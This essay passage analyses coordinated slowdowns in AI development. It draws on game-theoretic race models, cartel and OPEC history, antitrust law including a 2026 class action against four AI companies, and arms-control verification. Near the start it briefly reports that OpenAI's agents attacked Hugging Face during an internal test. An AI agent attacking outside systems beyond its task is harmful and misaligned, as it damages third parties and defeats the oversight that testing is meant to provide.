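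Secrecy therefore brings back the prisoners' dilemma in part of the range where open rivals could cooperate. With any lag, joint racing also remains a possible outcome at every level of danger, at least under a weaker test of equilibrium than before. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the lag.

The version with a lag assumes that hidden models pose no danger before release, which seems too optimistic, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. It also assumes that a late response still hurts the defector. But a state that had already won a decisive lead would have nothing to fear from retaliation, which is why *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance.

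More information about a rival isn't always better. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that can stop developing new technology but can never restart. The danger comes from development, so a firm can safely keep using the technology it has. With perfect information, both firms stop by the time the hazard exceeds the proportional gain in profit from advancing past a rival that has stopped, because each knows that the other will see it stop and then stop too.

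If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, each prefers to stop second, and if they are slow enough, both may race until disaster strikes. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If that suspicion is strong, they always race to disaster, but if it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race forever. Improving monitoring can then make matters worse before it helps, because firms come to prefer waiting for proof that the rival has stopped over stopping first.

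*Racing to Ruin* opens with remarks from Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors were certain to join it, and Amodei agreed. Their remarks show only that they prefer a joint pause to a joint race, a preference that players have in both a prisoners' dilemma and a stag hunt. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether they would keep to the pause if they could secretly break it.

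### The case for a stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, argues that anyone sufficiently worried about AI would keep to a treaty on superintelligence. It responds to writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that the temptation to break out of any such treaty would be too great.

In the essay's model, each of two sides chooses either to build a superintelligence or to pause. If neither builds, nothing changes. If one builds, it either wins at the other's expense or loses control of the system, which is a disaster for both. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. Losing to a rival is assumed to be as bad as winning is good.

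Let *W* be the value of winning, *L* the loss in a disaster and *q* the chance that the builder loses control. Building while the other side pauses is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qL* on average, and pausing is worth zero. A side that trusts its rival to pause should therefore pause too if *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *L*). The game is a prisoners' dilemma when *q* is below that threshold and a stag hunt when it is above.

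The crossover is at a 50% chance of disaster if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and at 10% if it is nine times as bad. The harm from losing to a rival doesn't appear in the formula, because a side that expects its rival to pause has no reason to fear losing. So even a strong fear of coming second doesn't necessarily turn the race into a prisoners' dilemma.

The fear of disaster still affects how much trust a pause requires. Under the essay's assumptions, a side should pause only if the chance that the other side will also pause is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qL*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good (*L* = 9*W*), a side must be certain that the other will pause when the risk of disaster is 10%, 63% confident when it is 15%, and 44% confident when it is 20%. Just above the 10% crossover, both sides can do best by pausing together, but almost any doubt about the other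 side can prevent it. Calling the game a stag hunt is therefore reassuring only when the risk is well above the crossover or when each side can check what the other is doing.

The model's crossover may also be too low, because it is based on a lone builder having the same chance of losing control as the winner of a race. A side whose rival had paused could take more care, which would make *q* smaller for the defector and breaking the pause more attractive. One commenter on the essay adds that leaders might value winning more than it assumes, because superintelligence could save them from ageing and death. The essay's author replies that government officials are not thinking about this, though heads of AI laboratories may be.

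Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model that lets one state be ahead of the other. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and ask how bad the catastrophe must be, relative to a safe win, before each state prefers to pause. The answers produce four situations:

- **Safe harmony:** the cost is so high that both states pause.
- **Trust:** both prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will race. This is a stag hunt.
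- **Preemption:** both race, because they fear the catastrophe less than being overtaken. This includes the prisoners' dilemma and is most likely when the states are nearly level.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the state behind sees its chance and races.

Symmetrical games can't represent subversion. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a follower that races to catch up does no harm, because it stops once it has caught up. In the game considered here, the follower gambles on overtaking a cautious leader. Even if two states fear catastrophe equally, a pause could fail because the weaker one has less to lose.

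Roussel and colleagues think there is limited but growing room for a moratorium, because experts and the public are becoming more worried. They offer little evidence on how governments weigh a catastrophe against a win. Their 15% figure is also a judgment drawn from surveys. In one survey of over 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

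### Speed against safety

In all these games, a developer can reduce the danger by going more slowly. An older line of work, starting with *Racing to the precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), examines how much safety developers sacrifice while they race. In that paper, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability, and taking precautions slows it down. Only the first system built matters, and its level of safety determines the risk of disaster.

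The teams also have a degree of enmity, *e*, between 0 and 1. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates this, a team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins and has no reason to reduce safety. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, so the shared danger barely deters the team. The main result is that each team can rationally reduce its own safety to improve its chances of winning, even though this makes a disaster likely for all.

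Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowing more about rivals' progress can increase the danger, because teams that choose their safety level only once use the information to judge how much safety they must sacrifice. This result seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh because the firms they study can keep adjusting their speed, and so can use the information to detect a defector and respond. Transparency is therefore more likely to help when developers can still slow down after learning what their rivals are doing.

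*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Beyond a certain market size, firms race even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

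This is close to Tan's argument, but the Chicago economists are more hopeful about what one firm can do. If it can convincingly commit to going slowly and investing in safety, they expect its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, for small changes among three equal laboratories, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory would keep without it. With four, it must be worth more than eight times that amount. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. In both models, restraint by one firm does less than a rule for all of them.

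Economists disagree about whether more competitors make the race worse. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that a race between two can be the most reckless, because with many rivals a small increase in risk-taking is less likely to decide the winner. Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda instead emphasises how competition diverts resources from safety. The temptation to defect can thus be severe with only two parties, as in a race between the United States and China.

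### Small steps

Polborn's earlier model also gives a reason to doubt that a large shared danger creates a stag hunt. Each player chooses how far to push a technology, and disaster follows if anyone passes an unknown critical point. The player who pushes furthest tends to win the prize. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a side either builds a superintelligence or doesn't, so defecting means accepting the whole risk at once. Polborn's players can instead go slightly further than their rivals.

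Suppose two players are level and the danger is still small. By going a little further, one of them raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55% and the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The step is worth taking even if a disaster would be 40 times as bad as winning is good. The other player then has the same reason to take the next step. If a slight lead is decisive enough, the only equilibrium is for everyone to go as far as they can, however much more they fear disaster than they value victory.

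Uncertainty led Barrett and Dannenberg's players to defect because one more chip made only a small difference to the danger. AI developers probably defect in a similar way, by training a slightly larger model or testing it for slightly less time. Rivals could remove the advantage by noticing and matching each step, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but small steps are harder to notice than a decision to abandon an agreement.

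### Whose beliefs decide

The temptation argument is strongest for developers and governments that think the danger is moderate. They are worried enough to prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, but not worried enough to keep slowing down if they could get ahead unnoticed. Those who think the danger is negligible face no dilemma, because they would rather race. Those who think it is very large have little to gain by defecting from a pause that others are keeping, though they may still race if they expect others to.

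Whether a risk is moderate depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with winning. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, said he would not go on if the chance that an atomic bomb would destroy the earth was more than about three in a million. By the essay's formula, that limit implies he considered the disaster more than 300,000 times as bad as winning was good. Polborn doubts that anyone could have calculated such a risk so precisely, but an AI developer with Compton's priorities would stop at a risk far below 10%.

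A developer that feared only for its profits would keep advancing even if the risk of disaster were well above 10%. The firms in the first example faced no dilemma until the risk reached 39%, and were not deterred from advancing alone until it reached 63%. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, Hassabis has called it probably non-negligible, and Altman has said only that it isn't zero. These estimates aren't enough to predict how their companies would behave, because Compton would have stopped at any of the figures given, while a company that cared only about profit might continue despite them.

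Restraint can fail even when most developers fear disaster. In Polborn's model, whether a given level of restraint can last depends entirely on the player who values winning most relative to avoiding disaster. The stability of a pause among five laboratories would therefore depend on the least worried of them, and a government that considered the danger exaggerated could make racing the best response for everyone else.

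## Output quotas, cartels and antitrust law

Producers in many industries have tried to earn more by jointly limiting their output. An output quota is an agreed limit on how much each producer may make, and a cartel is a group of rivals that agrees on quotas or prices so that scarcity raises what buyers pay. Each member could earn even more by secretly selling extra at the high price, so the history of cartels shows how well restraint lasts when members can profit by breaking it.

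### Why members exceed their quotas

Suppose that two firms sell the same product, that each unit costs 10 to make, and that the price is 100 minus the total number of units sold. A single owner of both firms would maximize profit by making 45 units and selling them at 55. The two firms can earn the same combined profit by agreeing to make 22.5 units each, which gives each firm 22.5 × (55 − 10) = 1,012.5.

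But if one firm keeps to its quota, the other can do better by exceeding its own. A firm that makes *x* units while its rival makes 22.5 earns *x*(67.5 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is 33.75. If both firms abandon the quota and each makes the most profitable amount given the other's output, each will make 30 units.

| | Output | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the quota | 22.5 each | 55 | 1,012.5 each |
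| One cheats | 33.75 and 22.5 | 43.75 | 1,139 for the cheat, 759 for the loyal firm |
| Open competition | 30 each | 40 | 900 each |

The extra units lower the price for both firms, but only the cheat earns revenue from them. The loyal firm loses 253, twice what the cheat gains.

Cheating is also most profitable when the other firm keeps to the agreement. A firm that raises its output from 22.5 units to the most profitable level gains 127 if its rival makes 22.5, 56 if the rival makes 30, and 32 if the rival makes 33.75.

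### How much patience a quota needs

If the firms meet only once, both cheat, but if they meet repeatedly, each can threaten to stop cooperating. In the simplest version, each firm keeps to its quota until someone cheats and then competes forever.

Let the discount factor, δ, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Keeping the quota forever is worth 1,012.5/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 1,139 now and 900 in every later period, or 1,139 + 900δ/(1 − δ). The quota therefore holds if

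δ ≥ (1,139 − 1,012.5)/(1,139 − 900) ≈ 0.53.

Firms do not need much patience to keep to a cartel's quotas. If a period is a year, cheating is profitable only for a firm that values next year's profit at about half of this year's or less. With more firms, each gets a smaller share of the cartel's profit, so the discount factor needed to deter cheating rises to 0.64 for five firms and 0.75 for ten.

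Slow detection raises the minimum discount factor faster. If a firm can cheat for *k* periods before its rival responds, the condition becomes δ<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 0.53. The discount factor must be at least 0.73 if detection takes two periods and 0.88 if it takes five.

### Secret cheating and price wars

George Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, asked how members of a cartel could catch a secret price cut. He reasoned that a firm that cheats can hide its prices but not the customers it wins, so its rivals have to judge whether they have lost more of their usual buyers than chance would explain. Cheating is more tempting when there are a few large buyers, since one secret deal wins a lot of business. Stigler thought collusion worked best against governments that open sealed bids in public, because everyone can see who undercut the agreed price.

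Rivals could easily catch a developer that broke a pause by selling a better model, because they would lose sales to it. They would not have that evidence if the developer used the model only for its own research.

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter studied firms that can see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. In their model, whenever the price falls below a certain trigger, the firms compete for a fixed time and then return to the quota. Nobody cheats, and every firm knows this, but they still have to fight these price wars because cheating would carry no penalty if they forgave every low price.

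The two firms above illustrate how much the quality of information matters. Suppose δ is 0.9, and the price is suspiciously low 10% of the time when both firms are loyal and 60% of the time when one cheats by making 33.75 units. A price war must then last at least four periods to deter cheating, and the firms are in price wars about 29% of the time. If loyal firms see a low price 20% of the time instead, the war must last 12 periods, and they are in price wars about 71% of the time.

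In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) had already found such a pattern in a railway cartel that shipped grain east from Chicago in the 1880s, when cartels were still legal in the United States. The railways alternated between cooperation and price wars, and he estimated that they charged 66% more when they cooperated.

A developer that sees a rival's model improve unexpectedly faces the same ambiguity, because the rival may have found a better method or may have trained in secret. Punishing on weak evidence would be more dangerous for AI developers than for railways. A price war costs each of the two firms 112.5 per period, but a burst of racing could cause the disaster that the agreement is meant to prevent. Developers may therefore hesitate to punish anyone, which would make cheating safer.

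### OPEC and other cartels

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has set production quotas, with interruptions, since 1982. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Jeff Colgan found that OPEC members produced more than their quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. He ran four tests and found little evidence that OPEC constrains their production.

Almoguera, Douglas and Herrera (2011), in *Testing for the Cartel in OPEC*, found some periods of collusion between 1974 and 2004, but found that on average OPEC did not raise prices above the level its members would have reached by competing (the bottom row of the table above).

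A country that exceeds its quota can still be showing some restraint if it produces less than it could. James Smith (2009) pointed out in *World Oil: Market or Mayhem?* that OPEC's production capacity had hardly grown since the early 1970s, although its members owned much of the world's cheapest oil. Not building capacity is closer to AI restraint than pumping less from existing wells, and it may be easier to sustain, because a country without spare wells cannot cheat by quickly raising output.

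Saudi Arabia cut its oil output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to little more than 2 million in the summer of 1985, making up for other OPEC members that exceeded their quotas. It then gave up and increased production, and the price of oil fell by more than half within months. Its cuts could offset the others' overproduction for a while because the price depends on total output, but the danger from AI may depend on the leading developer alone.

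Low output doesn't prove restraint. In the spring of 2018, OPEC and its partners reported that they had made about 150% of the cuts they had promised, largely because Venezuela's oil industry was collapsing.

Private cartels have done better than OPEC's record suggests. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow's review of the evidence, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many failed within a year and some lasted for decades. Cheating ended some, but new competitors and the difficulty of revising the agreement as conditions changed were bigger problems.

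*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that modern international cartels were less likely to break up if they had a plan for compensating members when demand shifted, and more likely to break up if they punished suspected cheats. Cartels that have to punish are probably already in trouble, so this doesn't show that punishment causes collapse.

These averages cover only the cartels that researchers know about. Attempts that failed at once often leave no trace, which makes cartels look more durable than they are, but the most successful secret cartels may never be discovered. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard (1991) estimated in *Price Fixing* that American authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of catching a cartel in any given year.

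A cartel that lasted five years would more than cover the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work, but would perhaps be too short for the long slowdown that Lifland considers necessary. The reasons cartels end are more worrying than how long they last, because the makers of open models are already close behind the leaders and a cap on computing power would need frequent revision as methods improve.

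### Where the comparison fails

AI restraint resembles an output quota in two ways. Each member cooperates by not selling output it could have sold, and its restraint increases what the others can gain by cheating, as in the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula.

A quota raises the price, so both firms earn 1,012.5 instead of 900 and see the gain every period. In the AI example, by contrast, two firms earn less by waiting together than by advancing together, unless there is a disaster. Developers therefore have to believe in a danger they may never see, because restraint may prevent it, whereas oil exporters only have to believe that scarcity raises prices.

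AI restraint also benefits people outside the agreement. A cartel's high prices help producers who haven't joined it, but at buyers' expense. If developers prevent a disaster, everyone benefits, including customers who wait longer for better models. The developers therefore receive a much smaller share of the benefit than cartel members do, which makes their incentive to cooperate weaker than society's interest in it.

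Some critics doubt that this difference is as large as developers suggest. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that pacing would create a cartel that benefits established companies like Anthropic. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that many fears about AI safety are sincere, but that the companies voicing them are also vulnerable to cheaper competitors.

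A joint slowdown could raise profits even if it prevented no disaster. Most of Anthropic's spending on computing goes to training, research and internal use. If its rivals slowed down too, it could train less, and part of that spending would become profit. Slower progress might also end the price cuts of 2026. If the companies would want the slowdown even without the danger, it would be an ordinary cartel.

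That outcome is unlikely if only the leading American companies slow down, because open models would catch up within months and customers would switch to them. It is more likely if the rules also slow the models that are catching up. Covering more developers therefore makes an agreement both better for safety and more useful to a cartel, so its coverage alone is not enough to tell which purpose it serves.

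### What rivals may agree to

American antitrust law exists largely because quotas harm buyers. In the two-firm example, buyers receive units worth 1,800 more than they pay for them under open competition, but only 1,012.5 more under the quota. Buyers lose 787.5 and the firms gain 225, so society is 562.5 worse off.

Now suppose that each unit also harms bystanders. The quota removes 15 units, so it makes society better off if the harm is more than 37.5 per unit. People who support a coordinated slowdown believe that AI does enough harm to bystanders for a limit to make society better off.

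Courts are reluctant to make that calculation. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

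Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, a court would judge a pacing agreement in one of two ways. If the court sees it as a "naked" restriction of output, with no purpose except to limit competition, it is illegal whatever its effects. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court applies the rule of reason and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight doubts that a safety justification would make a naked restriction legal.

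Authorities have applied similar reasoning to agreements about technology. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI developers likewise propose that rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, although the technology they would hold back may endanger the public, whereas the carmakers' technology would have protected it.

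Joint research carries much less antitrust risk than a joint slowdown. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies that notify the government of a joint research venture rule-of-reason treatment and limits their liability to actual rather than triple damages. But the Act generally does not protect an agreement that restricts the partners' research outside the venture, as a slowdown would. Holland & Knight draws a similar contrast between a joint promise to slow down and a joint promise to fund safety research while each company sets its own pace.

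The law treats contributing resources differently from agreeing to hold them back, even when the effect is the same. Suppose two developers have 100 chips each and cannot get more. If each gives ten chips to a shared safety project, both have 90 left for capability research. If they instead agree to use at most 90 for capability research, they have agreed to restrict output. A court could also treat the contribution as an output restriction if the developers chose its size in order to slow each other down. Even so, developers have a legal reason to prefer contributing to a shared project over agreeing to a limit.

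### The class action against four developers

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs, who seek to represent paying subscribers nationwide, claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

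The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' approving replies as acceptance. They take his statement that some discussions would need an antitrust waiver as proof that he understood the legal risk. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and a day later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

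The plaintiffs object to the companies slowing down together, but not to any company slowing down by itself. They do not claim that the companies' fears are fake. They argue that antitrust law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. That is very close to the Supreme Court's position in the engineers' case.

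None of the four companies commented immediately. SpaceXAI later tried to separate its part of the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). By 16 November the judge had refused the separation (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). That ruling did not decide whether the companies had made any agreement.

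The plaintiffs may have difficulty proving that the companies agreed to build less. Courts can infer an agreement when rivals knowingly accept an invitation, as the Supreme Court did in a 1939 case about film distributors. But saying that an essay is right is different from promising to build less, and neither Altman nor Musk offered a number, which a quota requires. Google kept releasing new models after the lawsuit, and if Anthropic decided alone to postpone its training run, it did what the plaintiffs say is allowed.

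Lehane's remark may be more useful to the plaintiffs, depending on what the companies were working on. Sharing test results would be fairly safe, but discussing release dates would not. Even if the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, they will have to show what subscribers lost because of it, which is as hard to measure as what the companies gave up.

On 12 November, four nonprofit organisations asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models. They accuse the companies of endangering public health, according to *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* (Tom's Guide). A court order of that kind would slow all five companies without any agreement between them.

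### Does safety coordination need an exemption?

Amodei wants the government to mediate discussions between laboratories, or at least to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, but Congress had enacted none by the time the subscribers sued.

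Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations have been sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor Lina Khan said existing laws already cover dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited laboratories to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under Biden, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that legitimate cooperation on safety is already legal.

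Other opponents are harsher. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes David Sacks telling the companies to stop pretending that they need antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies also fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest ones.

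Altman agrees with the sceptics that OpenAI doesn't need an antitrust exemption to start giving the public more confidence in its safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

Much of this disagreement arises because people use "safety coordination" to mean different activities. Companies that exchange information about vulnerabilities or attacks probably need no exemption. The antitrust agencies said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem, and Woodward has mentioned that statement as a model. But as Mondaq notes, the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Officials who say that safety cooperation is already legal are mostly defending information sharing, not coordination on pace.

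Kanter's claim that companies can be safe without coordinating works for ordinary defects. A carmaker can fix its own brakes, and its customers are safer whatever other carmakers do. The claim works less well for a shared danger, since a careful developer remains exposed to a catastrophe caused by a careless one. Anyone who believes AI poses such a danger has a reason to want coordination that Kanter's argument doesn't address, though they may still prefer that a regulator do the coordinating.

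The agencies could issue guidance as a compromise. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to the newsletter AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Most of the experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. A third supported an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

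Guidance has a serious weakness, which the September lawsuit illustrates. It sets out what the agencies will prosecute, but private plaintiffs can still sue for triple damages, and courts don't have to follow it, though they may find it persuasive. Companies that agreed on release dates with only a favourable letter from the Justice Department would be taking a large risk. Amodei is therefore probably right that a voluntary agreement on pace needs protection from Congress. But as sceptics point out, that protection would be easy to abuse, especially if it let companies set the limits themselves.

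Legislation that slows everyone down would avoid most of this problem. Companies can obey a legal limit without agreeing on it with their competitors, and antitrust law generally allows them to lobby for one together. A law would also bind new competitors, whose arrival has ended many cartels. The companies could still influence where the limit is set, so regulatory capture would remain a danger.

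No American law can bind Chinese developers working in China, but governments can make agreements that their companies can't. When an American trade union sued OPEC for price fixing in 1978, the courts dismissed the case because it concerned the acts of foreign states. A treaty between the United States and China to limit AI development would not be subject to the Sherman Act, though each government would still need a way to check that the other was complying.

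## Arms control and checking what has not been built

Governments that agreed to slow AI would be practising a kind of arms control, which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies. Gan applies their idea to AI in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The two sides only have to see that some weapons would leave both of them worse off, and they can do that without trusting each other or settling their quarrel. But states want much better evidence of compliance than cartels do, because a firm that keeps to a quota while its rival cheats loses some profit, whereas a state in that position may lose a war.

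### Receipts and absences

A country that has promised €1 billion to a fund can prove payment with a receipt that stays valid permanently. There is no equivalent receipt for a promise not to train a model above a certain size. The country has to show that no such model exists in any building under its control, and show it again the next month, because it could have started training one the day after the inspectors left.

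A search that finds nothing is also weaker evidence of restraint than a receipt is of payment. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a secret programme, and its inspectors would find such a programme half the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 5%. If inspectors who would find a programme nine times out of ten found nothing, the chance would fall to about 1%.

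Inspectors can more easily confirm that a state hasn't built something forbidden if it would be large, slow to build and useless for anything else. They can also watch a state destroy weapons it already has. This documents the destruction, much as a receipt documents a payment, but doesn't show that the state isn't building more.

Inspectors can take time to find violations, as long as they find them early enough for others to respond. Breakout means leaving an agreement, openly or secretly, to gain a lead before others can respond. The response window is the time a party has to answer a breakout before the lead becomes decisive. If a battleship takes three years to build, a rival that hears of it after one year can start its own long before the first one sails. If a weapon takes six months to build, hearing of it after one year would be too late.

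### When inspectors learn too much

States rarely limit their arms by agreement, although arming is expensive. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that states spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of world output. Two rivals could in principle agree to the outcome that an arms race would produce and save the money they would have spent on the race.

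Coe and Vaynman argue that states avoid arms control agreements partly because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help plan an attack. They consider the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state that wanted to be believed could let inspectors look anywhere.

In the model, one state can arm and the other can monitor it. Without a deal, the first state arms, and the second may respond by arming itself or going to war. With a deal, the second state offers the first better terms in their dispute, and withdraws the offer if it catches the first state arming.

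Let *λ* be the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and *τ* the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The attempt costs *k*, a successful one gains the cheat *G*, and the deal saves the two sides a total of *S* by avoiding a conflict. If the states value the future almost as much as the present, a deal can hold when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

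The left side is the most that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. For example, if *S* is 10, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 20%, monitoring has to catch 37.5% of unfinished attempts when the weapon is worth 30, and 87.5% when it is worth 50.

Satellites and spies may reveal enough to deter cheating. If they don't, the state being monitored has to admit inspectors. Inspectors who visit enough bases to rule out a secret weapon also see where the legal weapons are and how well they are defended. At some point, the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

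If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would face the same response as one that had armed without a deal, so signing would not weaken either state. For AI, this implies that a large forgone capability makes an agreement harder to check but does not rule one out. In the basic model, only one side can arm, but Coe and Vaynman report in an appendix that the main results hold when both can.

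Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections. Most of the obstructed visits involved Saddam Hussein's palaces or the Special Security Office, which was responsible both for hiding the weapons programmes and for protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials nevertheless took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

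Coe and Vaynman find the same problem between the world wars, when Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed its low stocks. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to a similar one in 1972, after satellites had made launchers easier to count. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure indicates the stakes, but not how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented.

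Critics doubt that inspection is the main obstacle. Debs and Monteiro argued in 2014 that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had given up its weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group later proved it at modest cost. But the Survey Group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen, so its success is poor evidence of what inspectors could achieve where a government can still obstruct them.

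Others put politics first. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals have to be open to a deal before it matters whether anyone can enforce it. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) argues that meaningful agreements are impossible because China and Russia do not want the stability that the United States wants. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that arms control succeeded in the past because agreements served several purposes at once, including gaining an advantage over the other side.

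Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. That is right if a deal can preserve that superiority. The argument is less convincing for a government that expects to win an AI race outright, because a deal would save it the expense of racing but deny it the victory.

### Three treaties

The record of particular treaties gives some idea of what states will forgo and how well others can check.

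| | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states gave up | Battleships above an agreed total, including dozens already afloat or under construction | All biological weapons | All American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| Military value | High | Disputed | High, though other missiles could reach many of the same targets |
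| How others checked | Spies and newspapers | No inspections | Satellites, and inspections for 13 years |
| How it ended | Japan withdrew, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 | Still in force, despite massive Soviet cheating | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |

The naval powers could do without inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard. The British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any under construction. Spies might miss a ship that was slightly too heavy, but a small excess hardly mattered. The United States ruled out limits on military aircraft because nobody could separate the military aircraft industry from the civilian one. The naval limits suppressed competition in large warships for more than a decade, although states went on arming in other ways. They ended when Japan openly withdrew, which inspections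 would not have prevented.

The Biological Weapons Convention is almost the reverse. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers saw little use for them in a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would risk exposing military and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats. This is much the same dilemma Coe and Vaynman describe.

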